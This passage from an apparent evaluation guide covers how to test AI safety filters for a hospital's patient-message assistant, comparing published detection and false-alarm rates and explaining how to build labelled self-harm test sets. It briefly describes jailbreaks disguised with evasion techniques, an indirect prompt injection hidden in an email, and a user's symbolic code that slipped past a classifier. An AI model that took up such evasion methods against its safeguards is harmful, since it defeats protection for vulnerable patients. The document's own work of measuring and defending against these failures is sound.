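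A vendor can come first in its own comparison without any dishonesty, because it trains its filter and writes its test around the same kinds of harm, the ones it considers important. Vendors also have little reason to publish comparisons in which they do badly.

### Clear-cut harmful content

The broadest independent test is BELLS-O, by Waibl and colleagues, none of whom works for a filter vendor. They ran 24 of their 33 systems on the set of 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, five times each, and averaged the results. These are some of them:

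| System | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general model | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard, default settings | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 18.3% | 0.0% |

Nine systems detected at least 92% of the harmful prompts with false-alarm rates below 2%. Qwen3Guard-8B detected 95.8% of harmful answers with no false alarms. The hospital group's vendor claims 95% detection and 1% false alarms, which these results make believable for text of this kind.

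But the researchers left out borderline items, which made the test easier. Although Qwen3Guard-8B raised no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs up to 1.3%, which would mean about 260 false alarms a week at the hospital group.

A filter that catches only 18% of plainly harmful requests is unlikely to do well on subtle ones. Lakera Guard wrongly flagged about one in five everyday requests, and at that rate the hospital's nurses would have to read about 4,000 harmless messages a week.

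### Disguised requests

Waibl and colleagues tested 19 systems on four collections of jailbreaks, including their own set of requests rewritten with 13 evasion techniques. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. A vendor could mislead buyers by quoting only the detection rate, even if the figure were accurate.

The second number depends on how the test's harmless prompts were labelled. These were ordinary requests in the same disguises as the attacks, such as an innocent question written in code or placed inside a role-play. Waibl and colleagues labelled them harmless because the test was for harmful intent. A security team that wants to block every attempt at manipulation might label them harmful, and would then count most of Lakera Guard's false alarms as correct detections.

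Results also varied widely around the average. Lakera Guard flagged 53.6% of the harmless prompts in the researchers' own set and about 96% in each of two others. In one of those two, all 836 harmless prompts were versions of a single sentence. The labelling decision doesn't explain the 20.3% false-alarm rate on everyday requests, because those requests weren't disguised.

All five specialized detectors in this test wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the disguised harmless prompts. General models did better. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 15.9%, and GPT-5-mini caught 81.5% with a rate of 7.6%. On prompt injection, however, a specialized detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 58.5% on jailbreaks. No general model caught more than 69.2% of the prompt injections.

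### Documented failures

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, took a different approach. They work at Giskard, an AI testing company, and wanted to know whether filters would have stopped failures that had really happened. They reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 in which a chatbot's misbehaviour was well documented. For each one they wrote a corrected version of the conversation, with the user's words unchanged. They then ran ten moderation systems and three general models on both sets:

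| System | Real failures flagged, of 68 | Corrected versions flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Lakera Guard | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| GPT-4o, a general model | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

The percentages in the right-hand column differ from the paper's "FPR" figures, which are the share of flags that were wrong. For Llama Guard, the paper's figure is 29.3%, but the filter flagged 12 of the 68 corrected conversations, a false-alarm rate of 17.6%. A deployer who compared the published figure with false-alarm rates from other tests would be comparing two different quantities.

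The low detection rates do not show that the vendors' claims were false. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, and a filter designed to detect hate or violence cannot detect that a chatbot has invented a refund policy. Many of the systems also judged one message at a time, so they could miss failures that were visible only across several turns. The general models had a considerable advantage because they received the whole conversation and descriptions of the ten hazards that the researchers had used as labels.

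Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark. But it does show that a filter can perform as advertised and still miss most of the problems in a service if those problems fall outside the filter's categories.

### Why results for Qwen3Guard-8B differ so much

Several groups have tested Qwen3Guard-8B, so it is the best example of how much a filter's measured accuracy depends on the test. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten downloadable filters on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy, at 85.3%. It got 91.0% of the 1,300 prompts from public collections right, but only 33.8% of the 145 new prompts written for the study.

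*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested the same filter on 13 public datasets as part of research on detecting a filter's errors without reading users' text. On average, the filter missed 46% of the items it should have flagged.

Two other developers have tested the filter as a competitor or point of comparison. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports miss rates of 8%, 15% and 26% on three test sets. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) covers only false alarms, on five collections of supposedly harmless text.

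| Test of Qwen3Guard-8B | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Waibl and colleagues, strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Waibl and colleagues, loose mode | 82.3% | 0.0% |
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, three test sets | 92%, 85%, 74% | 3%, 5%, 0% |
| Young, public prompts | about 90% | 7–9% |
| Young, new prompts | 29–36% | too few harmless prompts |
| Faulkner and colleagues, average of 13 datasets | 54% | 7% |
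| *SingProbe Technical Report*, harmless text only, strict mode | – | below 1% on every set |

Young reports accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts together, so the rates in those two rows are calculated from the paper's totals. The separate rates matter because 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, compared with about 800 of the 1,300 public ones. This difference doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy, because the detection rate also fell from about 90% to about a third.

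In Waibl and colleagues' test, switching the filter from strict to loose mode lowered detection by 12.6 percentage points. If the same difference applied to the hospital's 100 self-harm messages a week, the filter would miss about 18 instead of five. A single line of configuration can set the mode. According to *qwen3 guard*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for software that connects applications to this filter, text with a "controversial" verdict passes when the strict setting is off. Young's account of how the study's software read the verdicts mentions "safe" and "unsafe" but not "controversial", so the mode may explain some of the low score.

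Waibl and colleagues left out borderline items. Young included them, placing requests in believable professional settings such as research or security audits. Of the 145 new prompts, 47 are framed as research and 28 as business.

An independent test may count a prompt as harmful when the filter's maker does not. One of Young's new prompts is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" In another, a supposed supplier asks how to get access to a vendor database. A filter that allows the first question has arguably done its job, since security staff often ask it. Young reports very high agreement among the people who labelled the prompts, but they may have agreed on a policy that the filter's maker never adopted.

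The 46% miss rate has a similar explanation. Only two of Faulkner and colleagues' 13 datasets consist of plainly harmful requests, while four contain indirect prompt injections and one contains attempts to extract information. An email with a hidden instruction to forward a file, for example, may contain nothing that a harmful-content filter would detect. The average counted each dataset equally, so these tasks had a large effect on it.

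False-alarm rates also depend on which harmless items are tested. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the mid-sized Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged less than 1% of every harmless collection, even in strict mode. In *Exstill*, it wrongly flagged more than twice as many items as the developers' own filter, whose rate was 9.8%. A vendor could choose either kind of test and report the result truthfully.

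Only 145 of the prompts were new, but Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for that set, so chance cannot explain a drop of 57 points. The larger problem is that Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to get past filters, so they are not a random sample of what users send. The result is good evidence that the filter has a weakness, but not that it would miss two-thirds of the harmful messages in a real service.

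A poor setup is less likely to explain Qwen3Guard-8B's results. Young tried seven instruction templates on the full set of prompts, and the filter's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. Google's ShieldGemma-2B, by contrast, ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

### Training on public test data

Young suggests another explanation. The filter may have seen the public prompts during training, a problem researchers call benchmark contamination. Test collections are freely available online, and a vendor may include them in its training data on purpose, by accident, or through another dataset that copied them. The filter can then score well by recognizing particular prompts, which doesn't help it judge unpublished messages.

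All nine filters for which Young lists separate results did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 points. Either contamination or harder prompts could explain the drops, and the study can't separate the two because the new prompts were both unpublished and more subtle. Young says contamination remains unproven.

Outsiders usually can't check whether a filter's training data overlaps with a benchmark. *TRACE* (2026) lists what is known about the training of many filters. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million items of in-house data, and Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on in-house data of unstated size. NVIDIA used a named dataset of 514,617 items for its filter, so outsiders have at least something to compare with a benchmark.

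*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data, but a score of 0.000 on 200 prompts from another collection, JBB-Behaviors. The paper treats this as evidence of memorization. That may be right, but JBB-Behaviors contains plainly worded requests, half harmful and half harmless. A detector built to find the tricks used in attacks might flag none of them because they contain no tricks.

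BELLS-O provides some evidence that contamination is not the main reason for Qwen3Guard-8B's high scores. Of its 1,100 harmful prompts, 420 came from existing collections, and the researchers wrote or generated the other 680. The filter missed about 56 prompts. Even if all the misses were among the new prompts, it caught about 92% of those, so it can recognize clearly harmful requests that it has never seen. Its low score in Young's test probably has more to do with how subtle and debatable the prompts were than with how new they were.

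Test data can also favour a filter without any leak. Waibl and colleagues used a version of a Mistral model to generate some of their prompts, and in their first run a small Mistral model scored far above the other systems, with a detection rate of about 97%. They suspected that it was picking up traces of the related model's writing style. After another model paraphrased the generated prompts, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

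### What a deployer can learn from published results

Published tests are useful for drawing up a shortlist. If a filter does badly on clear-cut content in an independent test, a deployer can reasonably drop it without further work, but a good result is less conclusive. The nine best systems on BELLS-O's incoming prompts were within three points of one another, while Qwen3Guard-8B's detection rate varied by about 60 points between test sets. Once a deployer has ruled out the weak products, its own mix of messages may matter more than which leading filter it buys.

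Young goes further and concludes that a filter should be judged mainly by how well it generalizes to new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop in the study, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it also wrongly refused 25.7% of the harmless prompts, which would mean about 5,100 false alarms a week at the hospital group. A small drop doesn't make a poor filter useful, so a deployer still needs to know both error rates on text like its own.

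Another limit is that many products have no independent test results. Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing, though Waibl and colleagues included some. Where results exist, they may be for a different version or setting from the one on sale.

Published rates can also leave out failures that would matter in use. Waibl and colleagues excluded responses that contained no verdict, so the 61.9% detection rate for gpt-oss-20b, a general model, covers only the prompts on which it gave one, on average 1,124 of the 1,400 incoming prompts. In Young's test, NVIDIA's filter answered 13.6% of prompts at length instead of labelling them. When a filter returns no usable verdict, Mozilla.ai's software treats the message as unsafe. Other software might let the message through, and the vendor's detection rate would not reflect this.

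Little published evidence covers the self-harm messages that the hospital group most needs its filter to catch. Qwen3Guard-8B, a leading filter, caught 91 of the 100 self-harm prompts in BELLS-O, with an interval of 84% to 95%. Even on these clear-cut prompts, it scored below the 95% that the hospital's vendor claims, and only the top of the interval reaches that figure. The example that Waibl and colleagues print is a direct request for a fatal dose of cold medicine, but a patient might instead mention, while asking about a repeat prescription, that there doesn't seem much point in carrying on. Young's new set has ten prompts about mental health crises, and none of these tests used real messages from patients. They don't show whether the hospital's filter would catch 95% of such messages or half of them, so the hospital will have to run its own test.

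## Writing the test plan and building a labelled local test set

The hospital group can't yet test its vendor's claim of 95% detection and 1% false alarms, because the claim leaves out what counts as a self-harm message, which version and settings produced the figures, and what text the vendor tested the filter on. The group has to settle these points with the vendor in writing before it collects any messages. Otherwise, if the result is poor, the two sides could argue about what the claim meant.

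### Turning the claim into a testable statement

The definition of the harm is the hardest gap to fill. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) point out that people use the name "suicide content detection" both for judging whether a text is harmful to its readers, which matters to a publisher, and for judging whether its author is at risk, which matters to a clinician. A patient who writes "I wish I wasn't here" may need a phone call even though the text is not harmful to readers.

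Krishnan and colleagues grade the author's risk at four levels, adapted from a scale that clinicians use:

- Indicator: the text mentions suicide, but nothing suggests that the writer is at risk.
- Ideation: the writer feels hopeless or wishes not to exist, but has no plan.
- Behavior: the writer is considering methods or has access to the means.
- Attempt: the writer describes a past or imminent attempt, or says goodbye.

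A hospital could use these levels, but it would have to decide which ones the filter should flag, and the levels don't always match whether a message needs attention. A daughter who writes that her father talks about ending his life belongs at the lowest level because she isn't at risk herself, but a nurse would want to see her message. A patient who lists a 1998 overdose in a medical history belongs at the highest level but may not need any help.

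These choices can greatly change the measured detection rate. Suppose that 60 of the hospital's 100 weekly self-harm messages are at the Behavior or Attempt level and 40 are at the Ideation level, and that the filter flags 57 of the 60 and 20 of the 40. The detection rate is 95% if the vendor counts only the two higher levels, but 77% if the hospital counts all three. Under the vendor's definition, the 20 flagged Ideation messages would also count as false alarms.

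The remaining gaps are easier to fill. The hospital's plan might look like this, with invented details:

| | Vendor's advertisement | Hospital's plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | "Self-harm" | Ideation, Behavior and Attempt, plus reports that somebody else is at risk |
| **Side** | Not stated | Incoming patient messages |
| **Version** | Not stated | Version 3.2 |
| **Mode and cutoff** | Not stated | Strict mode, flagging scores of 0.50 or more |
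| **Data** | Not stated | English messages from adult patients over the past 12 months |
| **Unit** | Not stated | One message, not a whole conversation |
| **Error rates** | 95% detection, 1% false alarms | The same two rates, calculated separately |

The hospital can then test the statement that version 3.2, in strict mode with a cutoff of 0.50, flags at least 95% of incoming messages that meet the hospital's definition of self-harm and at most 1% of other incoming messages. If the hospital also wants to filter the assistant's answers, it needs a separate statement and test.

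The name of a hosted filter may not be enough to identify later which version was tested. Krishnan and colleagues tested OpenAI's service under the name "omni-moderation-latest", which refers to whichever version is current. A hospital should use a dated version name if the vendor offers one, and otherwise record the dates of the test.

APHL advises laboratories to read the manufacturer's statement of intended use before choosing samples, because manufacturers often exclude some groups of patients. A laboratory that wants to test an excluded group must establish the test's performance using samples from that group. Likewise, if the hospital's assistant also serves teenagers but the vendor's claim covers only adults, the hospital has no claim to verify for teenagers.

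APHL's outline for a laboratory's plan also works well here. The plan states the reason for the study, the method for each characteristic, the number and type of samples, the pass marks and the analysis. The laboratory director approves it before testing starts. Staff may change the plan later, but they must record and justify each change, and the final report must explain any effect on the results. This makes it harder to lower a pass mark quietly after a disappointing result.

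### What to request from the vendor

Most of the missing details are in the vendor's files, so the hospital should ask for them before designing its own test:

| Request | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| The labelling policy, with examples of borderline cases | To see whether the vendor's definition matches its own |
| The version, mode and cutoff behind the published figures | To test the same configuration |
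| The source, dates, languages and lengths of the test items | To judge how closely they resemble patient messages |
| The rule for leaving items out | To learn whether the vendor dropped the hard cases |
| The number of harmful and harmless items, and the errors on each | To tell 19 out of 20 from 950 out of 1,000 |
| Who labelled the items, and how often they agreed | To judge how far to trust the figures |
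| The public collections and language models used in training | To avoid test items that the filter has already seen or may recognize |
| The handling of overlong messages, timeouts and missing verdicts | To count failures that the published rates may omit |

A vendor may have good reason to withhold its test items, since publishing them would spoil them for future tests, but it has much less reason to withhold the cutoff or the number of items.

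If the vendor won't give its definition, settings and error counts, the hospital should establish the filter's performance itself instead of trying to verify the claim. It writes its own definition, chooses its own settings and bases its pass marks on what its patients need. It also tests more widely, as a laboratory must when a manufacturer gives no specifications. A poor result wouldn't prove the vendor's figure false, because the vendor may have measured something else, but it would still be a good reason not to buy.

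If the vendor withholds only some information, the hospital only has to make up for that gap. For example, if the vendor won't name its training data, the hospital can assume that the filter was trained on every public collection and leave those collections out of the pass-or-fail result.

### Where test items come from

APHL prefers real patient samples and accepts contrived ones when real ones are unavailable or unsuitable. The same order of preference makes sense for text, because each substitute for real messages has its own bias:

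| Source | Main advantage | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Past traffic** | Real wording from the deployer's own users | Few harmful items, unless staff search for them, and then the search method shapes the set |
| **Incident reports** | Failures that really happened | Only failures that somebody noticed |
| **Items written by staff** | Can cover rare and dangerous cases | More direct and tidier than what users write |
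| **Public collections** | Cheap, and labelled already | The filter may have trained on them or on similar text |
| **Synthetic text** | Any quantity on any subject | The filter may recognize the style of the model that wrote it |

A random sample of past traffic is the fairest source of test messages, but it takes a lot of reading to find the few relevant ones. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in only six, even though people use the service for mental health support. At the hospital group's base rate, 600 messages would contain about three.

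Organizations can also use medical records to find harmful messages. In *Building a Natural Language Processing Artificial Intelligence to Predict Suicide-Related Events* (2023), Bhandarkar, Arya and colleagues searched messages that patients had sent through an online portal between 2013 and 2017. They selected 420 messages that were followed by a suicide-related event within 30 days and 420 that were not. No filter influenced the choice, so the method can find messages that a filter would miss. But a patient may have written about a sore knee a week before an overdose, so staff would still have to read and label every message. The method also misses patients who wrote about suicide and then got help in time.

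Incident reports are too selective to give a detection rate, but they can show that a claimed rate is too high. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) shows that if a system has made T correct detections and people have confirmed C misses, its detection rate can't be higher than T/(T + C). If the hospital group runs its filter in log-only mode for 13 weeks, finds 900 correct flags and learns of 100 missed messages from nurses and relatives, the filter's detection rate over that period was at most 90%, which is below the vendor's claim. If there were actually about 1,300 self-harm messages, the filter missed about 400, including 300 that nobody reported, and its true rate was only 69%. The count of correct detections has to be complete, because leaving some out would make the limit too low.

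Staff can write test cases of kinds that rarely appear in real traffic, but a filter may score very differently on these than on real messages. Krishnan and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service on 516 posts from a suicide forum and on 405 single sentences written by clinicians. Its F1 score for separating higher from lower risk was about 0.86 on the posts and 0.40–0.43 on the sentences, because it rated many low-risk sentences too high. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, since F1 depends on the mix of items and the researchers chose the cutoffs using scores for the forum posts. Still, a hospital that tested the filter only on sentences written by its nurses could badly misjudge it.

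Real users also write messages that test writers would be unlikely to invent. One Ash user made up a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours showed how strong the urge was. When the user later wrote only in this code, the safety classifier missed the messages.

Laboratories sometimes "spike" a sample by adding the substance they want to detect to material known not to contain it. A nurse could similarly take a real message about parking or a repeat prescription and add a sentence about not wanting to go on. This keeps the rest of the message realistic, although the added sentence may stand out more than a patient's own words would.

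Public test sets can favour filters that trained on similar material, even when the test items are new. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a filter had an F1 score of 87.5% on a public test set after training on the same collection's training data. The same design scored 82.1% after training on a different collection. A test set built by a filter's developer can favour that filter in a similar way. In *EGS* (2026), Fei, Guo and colleagues built a synthetic collection of school pupils' questions and tested their own filter on 1,000 held-out items. Their filter scored 0.852 and Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.736, but on XSTest, which outsiders built, Qwen3Guard scored higher, with 0.951 to their filter's 0.904. The developers attribute their lower XSTest score to deliberately stricter standards for children, which is plausible, but a buyer with other standards would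 get a different ranking.

Synthetic text may be slightly too easy as well. Waibl and colleagues paraphrased their generated prompts to disguise the model's style, but 20 of 24 systems still did better on them than on the other prompts. The median difference was 2.8 percentage points, which is large enough to matter when the claim is 95%. A hospital that needs synthetic items should generate them with a model unrelated to the filter, have nurses rewrite them, and report the results separately.

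Real test sets often mix several sources. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes test sets for six new kinds of threat that were built from live traffic, plus a few harmless items that security staff wrote where the traffic didn't supply enough. The hospital group would more likely have plenty of harmless messages and few harmful ones. It should record the source of every item so that it can check whether a good overall score depends on the easy items.

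### Finding the messages that the filter misses

The quickest way to collect harmful messages is to run the filter over past traffic and keep what it flags. But a test set built this way can't contain any of the filter's misses, so the filter will appear to detect everything.

The Ash study shows how many real cases a test set can leave out when it is drawn from a filter's own flags. Stamatis and colleagues had a language model judge 20,000 conversations, four times each, and compared its verdicts with those of Ash's safety classifier. The model flagged 800 conversations. The classifier had caught 456 of them, and clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. A test set drawn from the classifier's flags would have included none of those 80. The classifier caught at most 85% of the real cases that the model flagged, a figure that assumes all 456 were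 real. In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the chatbot itself gave the user crisis resources, so the classifier's misses rarely left anyone without help.

A second detector is useful because it makes different mistakes, though it will also miss some kinds of cases. In the 600 randomly chosen conversations, the language model flagged all six real cases, but with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as 54%. The hospital should therefore also read a random sample of messages that neither system flagged.

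It can do this efficiently with stratified sampling, dividing the traffic into groups and reading a larger share of those more likely to contain relevant messages. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) develops this method for estimating a filter's detection rate and applies it to Reddit. Suppose a second model sorts a week of the hospital group's 20,000 messages into 1,000 that might concern self-harm and 19,000 that probably don't. Nurses read all of the first 1,000 and find 81 self-harm messages, of which the filter flagged 77. They also read a random 1,000 of the other 19,000 and find one more, which the filter missed.

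A simple count gives a detection rate of 77 out of 82, or 94%. But the nurses read only one in 19 messages in the larger group, so the single message they found there represents about 19. The better estimate is 77 out of 100, or 77%. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on one message, but the simple count would have been misleading. The hospital therefore needs to record how it chose each item and what share of its group the nurses read.

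### Keeping part of the set sealed

The hospital should divide its labelled items into a working portion and a sealed portion before anyone tries the filter on them. Staff can use the working portion to check the connection, compare modes and investigate errors. They run the filter on the sealed portion only after the settings are final, and compare only that result with the pass mark. If staff try ten cutoffs on the same items and keep the best, part of that cutoff's apparent advantage will be luck.

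The two portions must not overlap in less obvious ways. Patients often repeat themselves, so all messages from one patient should go into the same portion, and staff should remove near-identical texts such as replies to the same appointment reminder. If the vendor hosts the filter, the vendor receives every item the hospital tests. The set then stays sealed only if the vendor agrees not to keep the messages or train on them, and even with that agreement the hospital should replace some items before the next round.

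### The labelling policy and the labellers

The labelling policy turns the definition in the test plan into instructions that two people can apply independently. Besides the levels of risk, it should explain how to label recurring hard cases: old attempts in a medical history, jokes, worries about relatives, questions about a safe dose, and refusals to continue treatment. It should also state whether labellers read only the message or the whole conversation. The coded messages in the Ash study, for example, could not be understood without the earlier explanation. If the filter processes one message at a time, the hospital could label each message both with and without its context. The hospital could then distinguish failures to recognize plain evidence in the message from failures that no single-message filter could avoid.

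The labellers need to know the subject. For self-harm, the hospital should use mental health nurses, psychologists or psychiatrists. They should work independently and without seeing the filter's verdicts.

Researchers disagree about whether to train labellers first. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians completed training and calibration before rating 90 simulated conversations, without knowing which chatbot had produced each one. Krishnan and colleagues deliberately skipped training. One psychiatrist wrote the policy and labelled all 516 posts, and two others labelled 20 of them using only the written policy. Each pair of psychiatrists differed on two or three of the 20, and never by more than one level. Training makes the final labels more consistent, but skipping it shows whether the policy is clear to people who didn't write it. A hospital can get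 both benefits by having labellers rate a small batch before any training, revising the policy where they disagree, and then training them to label the rest.

### Measuring agreement

The percentage of items on which two labellers agree can be misleading, because two people who rarely mark anything as harmful will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. APHL recommends kappa when a laboratory has only an imperfect standard to compare a test with, and a clinician's reading of a message is also an imperfect standard.

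Suppose two nurses label 200 messages from a set that the hospital has enriched with likely self-harm messages:

| | Nurse B: self-harm | Nurse B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurse A: self-harm** | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| **Nurse A: other** | 4 | 150 | 154 |
| **Total** | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. The nurses agree on 40 + 150 = 190 messages, so the observed agreement is 190/200 = 0.95.
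2. Nurse A marks 23% of messages as self-harm and Nurse B marks 22%. By chance they would both choose "self-harm" for 0.23 × 0.22 = 0.051 of the messages and both choose "other" for 0.77 × 0.78 = 0.601. The chance agreement is therefore about 0.651.
3. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible: (0.95 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.651) = 0.86.

By convention, a kappa above 0.80 is close to perfect. Suppose instead that the nurses had labelled 200 messages from ordinary traffic. Both marked one message as self-harm, and each marked five others that the other nurse did not. They would again agree on 190 of the 200, but kappa would be only 0.14, because they agreed on only one of the 11 messages that either of them marked as self-harm.

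Even with the good result, the two nurses disagreed on 10 of the 50 messages that at least one of them marked as self-harm. With a fifth of the possible positives in dispute, the hospital can't tell a filter that detects 95% of self-harm messages from one that detects 90%. It has to settle the disputes, and it may also need to correct the final rates for errors that remain in the labels.

A third expert usually settles disagreements between labellers. Stamatis and colleagues had two psychologists review each conversation. The two agreed on 332 of 343, and a third psychologist decided the other 11. The hospital should keep the original labels alongside the final ones. If a dispute reveals a gap in the policy, staff should amend the policy and relabel every similar item before running the filter.

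The hospital should keep the disputed items in its test set, because its filter will have to handle messages like them. Fei and colleagues discarded ambiguous items, and Waibl and colleagues left out borderline ones, which gives cleaner labels but an easier test. The hospital should report its results both with and without the disputed items.

### Letting a language model supply the labels

Expert labelling is slow. Giving the policy to a language model and using its answers as reference labels is faster, but the labels may depend on which model the deployer chooses. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automatic judges on 600 chatbot replies, half of which complied with a harmful request and half of which were refusals. All eight judges agreed on whether a reply was unsafe in only 55.5% of cases.

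That figure makes the judges look less reliable than they probably were. One judge only matched keywords, and it agreed with one of the language models on just 59.9% of replies. The closest pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 94.2%. Even if eight judges were each right 93% of the time and made their errors independently, they would all agree on only about 56% of items. Two of the eight also used the same model with different instructions, so they weren't fully independent. The study shows that the choice of judge can change many labels, but not that each judge was wrong nearly half the time.

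Two human labellers did better on a sample of only 40 of the replies, reaching a kappa of 0.949 on whether each was harmful. The human labels also contradicted the public collection's own labels, which came from a classifier, on 12 of 145 items (8%). The researchers had picked most of these items because a judge had changed its verdict on them, so the error rate in the whole collection may be lower.

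Other studies are more favourable to language models as labellers. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two models and three people labelled 80 examples. The average kappa between a model and a person was 0.741, compared with 0.683 between two people. On that task, replacing a person with a model would not have made the labels less consistent. Fei and colleagues report that three experts agreed with the study's automated labels on 93.2% of a sample of 1,000.

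Models do worse on borderline and clinical judgements. For *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people checked each model-generated label against a written rule. Individual people agreed with the label on 88.1% of the simplest requests but on only 72.6% of replies the researchers had written to fall near the edge of the rule. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models judged chatbots' replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria. A good overall figure may therefore hide a criterion on which the model performs poorly.

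The closest evidence for the hospital comes from Krishnan and colleagues, who gave language models the psychiatrist's own definitions. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the psychiatrist's choice among the four levels on 59% of the posts, and the newer Claude Fable 5 did so on 52%. The psychiatrists matched each other on 85–90% of their 20 posts. Most of the models' errors were off by one level, so they would matter less if the hospital needed only a yes or a no. But an error between Indicator and Ideation would still turn a message that needs attention into one that doesn't.

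Another danger is that the labelling model and the filter make the same mistakes, which inflates the filter's measured detection rate. Suppose 100 messages are about self-harm, and the filter catches 85. The labelling model recognizes those 85 but only five of the 15 that the filter missed. The test set then contains 90 messages labelled as self-harm, and the filter appears to detect 85 of 90, or 94%, when its true rate is 85%. The other ten messages are labelled harmless, so the test counts the filter as correct for letting them through.

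A model is therefore better used to find candidate messages and sort them for review than to decide the reference labels. If the hospital lets a model label the obviously harmless messages, clinicians should check a random sample of them without seeing the model's labels.

### A test set drawn from production work

*External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) describes a test set that combines several of these practices. The set comes from a live safety system that processes about 12 billion tokens (word fragments) a day. It has 1,500 items, 934 risky and 566 harmless. The developers altered some of the risky items to make them more adversarial. A policy with up to three levels of categories defines the labels.

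A language model drafted the labels, three people cross-checked them, and a quality inspector verified the result. Sun and Zhang report consistency above 95%, but they don't give a kappa or the number of disputes. If the three people could see the draft labels, they may have accepted some they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The developers kept the test set separate from the roughly 300,000 training examples behind the system's stored guidance, and removed duplicates.

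The results show why a test plan must specify what counts as a correct verdict. Without the stored guidance, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model recognized 95.7% of the risky items as risky and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the harmless ones, but it chose the exact category for only 46.7% of all items. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 95.7% figure to a customer who needs the filter to choose the exact category.

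About 62% of the items are risky, far more than in normal traffic, and Sun and Zhang warn against using overall accuracy on the set to estimate accuracy in live use. The hospital group's set would need a similarly high share of risky items and the same warning. Sun and Zhang also withhold the original text to protect privacy, so outsiders can't check the labels.

### Privacy and the labellers' welfare

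In the United States, the HIPAA privacy rule generally allows a hospital to use patient messages to check the quality of its own services. A vendor that handles those messages for the hospital normally has to sign a data protection agreement first. The hospital's privacy office should approve the plan before anyone extracts messages. Staff should then remove names and other identifying details, limit who can open the test set, and set a date for deleting it.

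Asking for consent gives patients more control but may bias the sample. Stamatis and colleagues used de-identified conversations from users who had agreed to share data for research, and a university ethics board found the study exempt from full review. They note that users who consent may differ from others in distress, trust or how they use the service.

Reading hundreds of messages about suicide can also harm the people who label them. The psychiatrists who worked with Krishnan and colleagues set their own pace and could pause or stop at any time. A hospital should offer its labellers the same freedom, along with short sessions, some harmless messages mixed in and somebody to talk to. It also has to limit how much they review. Stamatis and colleagues first sent clinicians every conversation that the classifier had missed and the language model had flagged in at least one of four runs.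 This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could sustainably review, so the researchers raised the threshold to three runs.

Labellers also need a way to act on what they read. If a recent message suggests that a patient is still in danger and nobody has replied, the labeller must be able to alert a clinician who can identify the patient, even though the test set contains no names.

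## How many test cases are needed and what counts as a pass

To reliably distinguish a filter that detects 95% of self-harm messages from one that detects 85%, the hospital group needs to test more labelled messages than the few dozen samples laboratories usually run.

### What customary laboratory studies can show

Most published advice on yes-or-no tests is to use between 10 and 30 positive samples and as many negative ones. APHL suggests 20 of each, and a worked example from COLA (2024) uses 10 of each. According to *Program death ligand‐1 immunocytochemistry in lung cancer cytological samples*, the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, recommends at least 10 of each for a new tissue stain and more than 90% agreement with the comparison stain. *Estimating Clinical Agreement for a Qualitative Test* (Westgard, Garrett and Schilling, 2020) reports that the FDA recommended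 30 of each for Covid-19 tests.

Even a perfect score on so few samples leaves a lot of doubt:

| Positive samples, all detected | Lowest true detection rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 (COLA's example, the College's minimum for stains) | 74% |
| 20 (APHL) | 86% |
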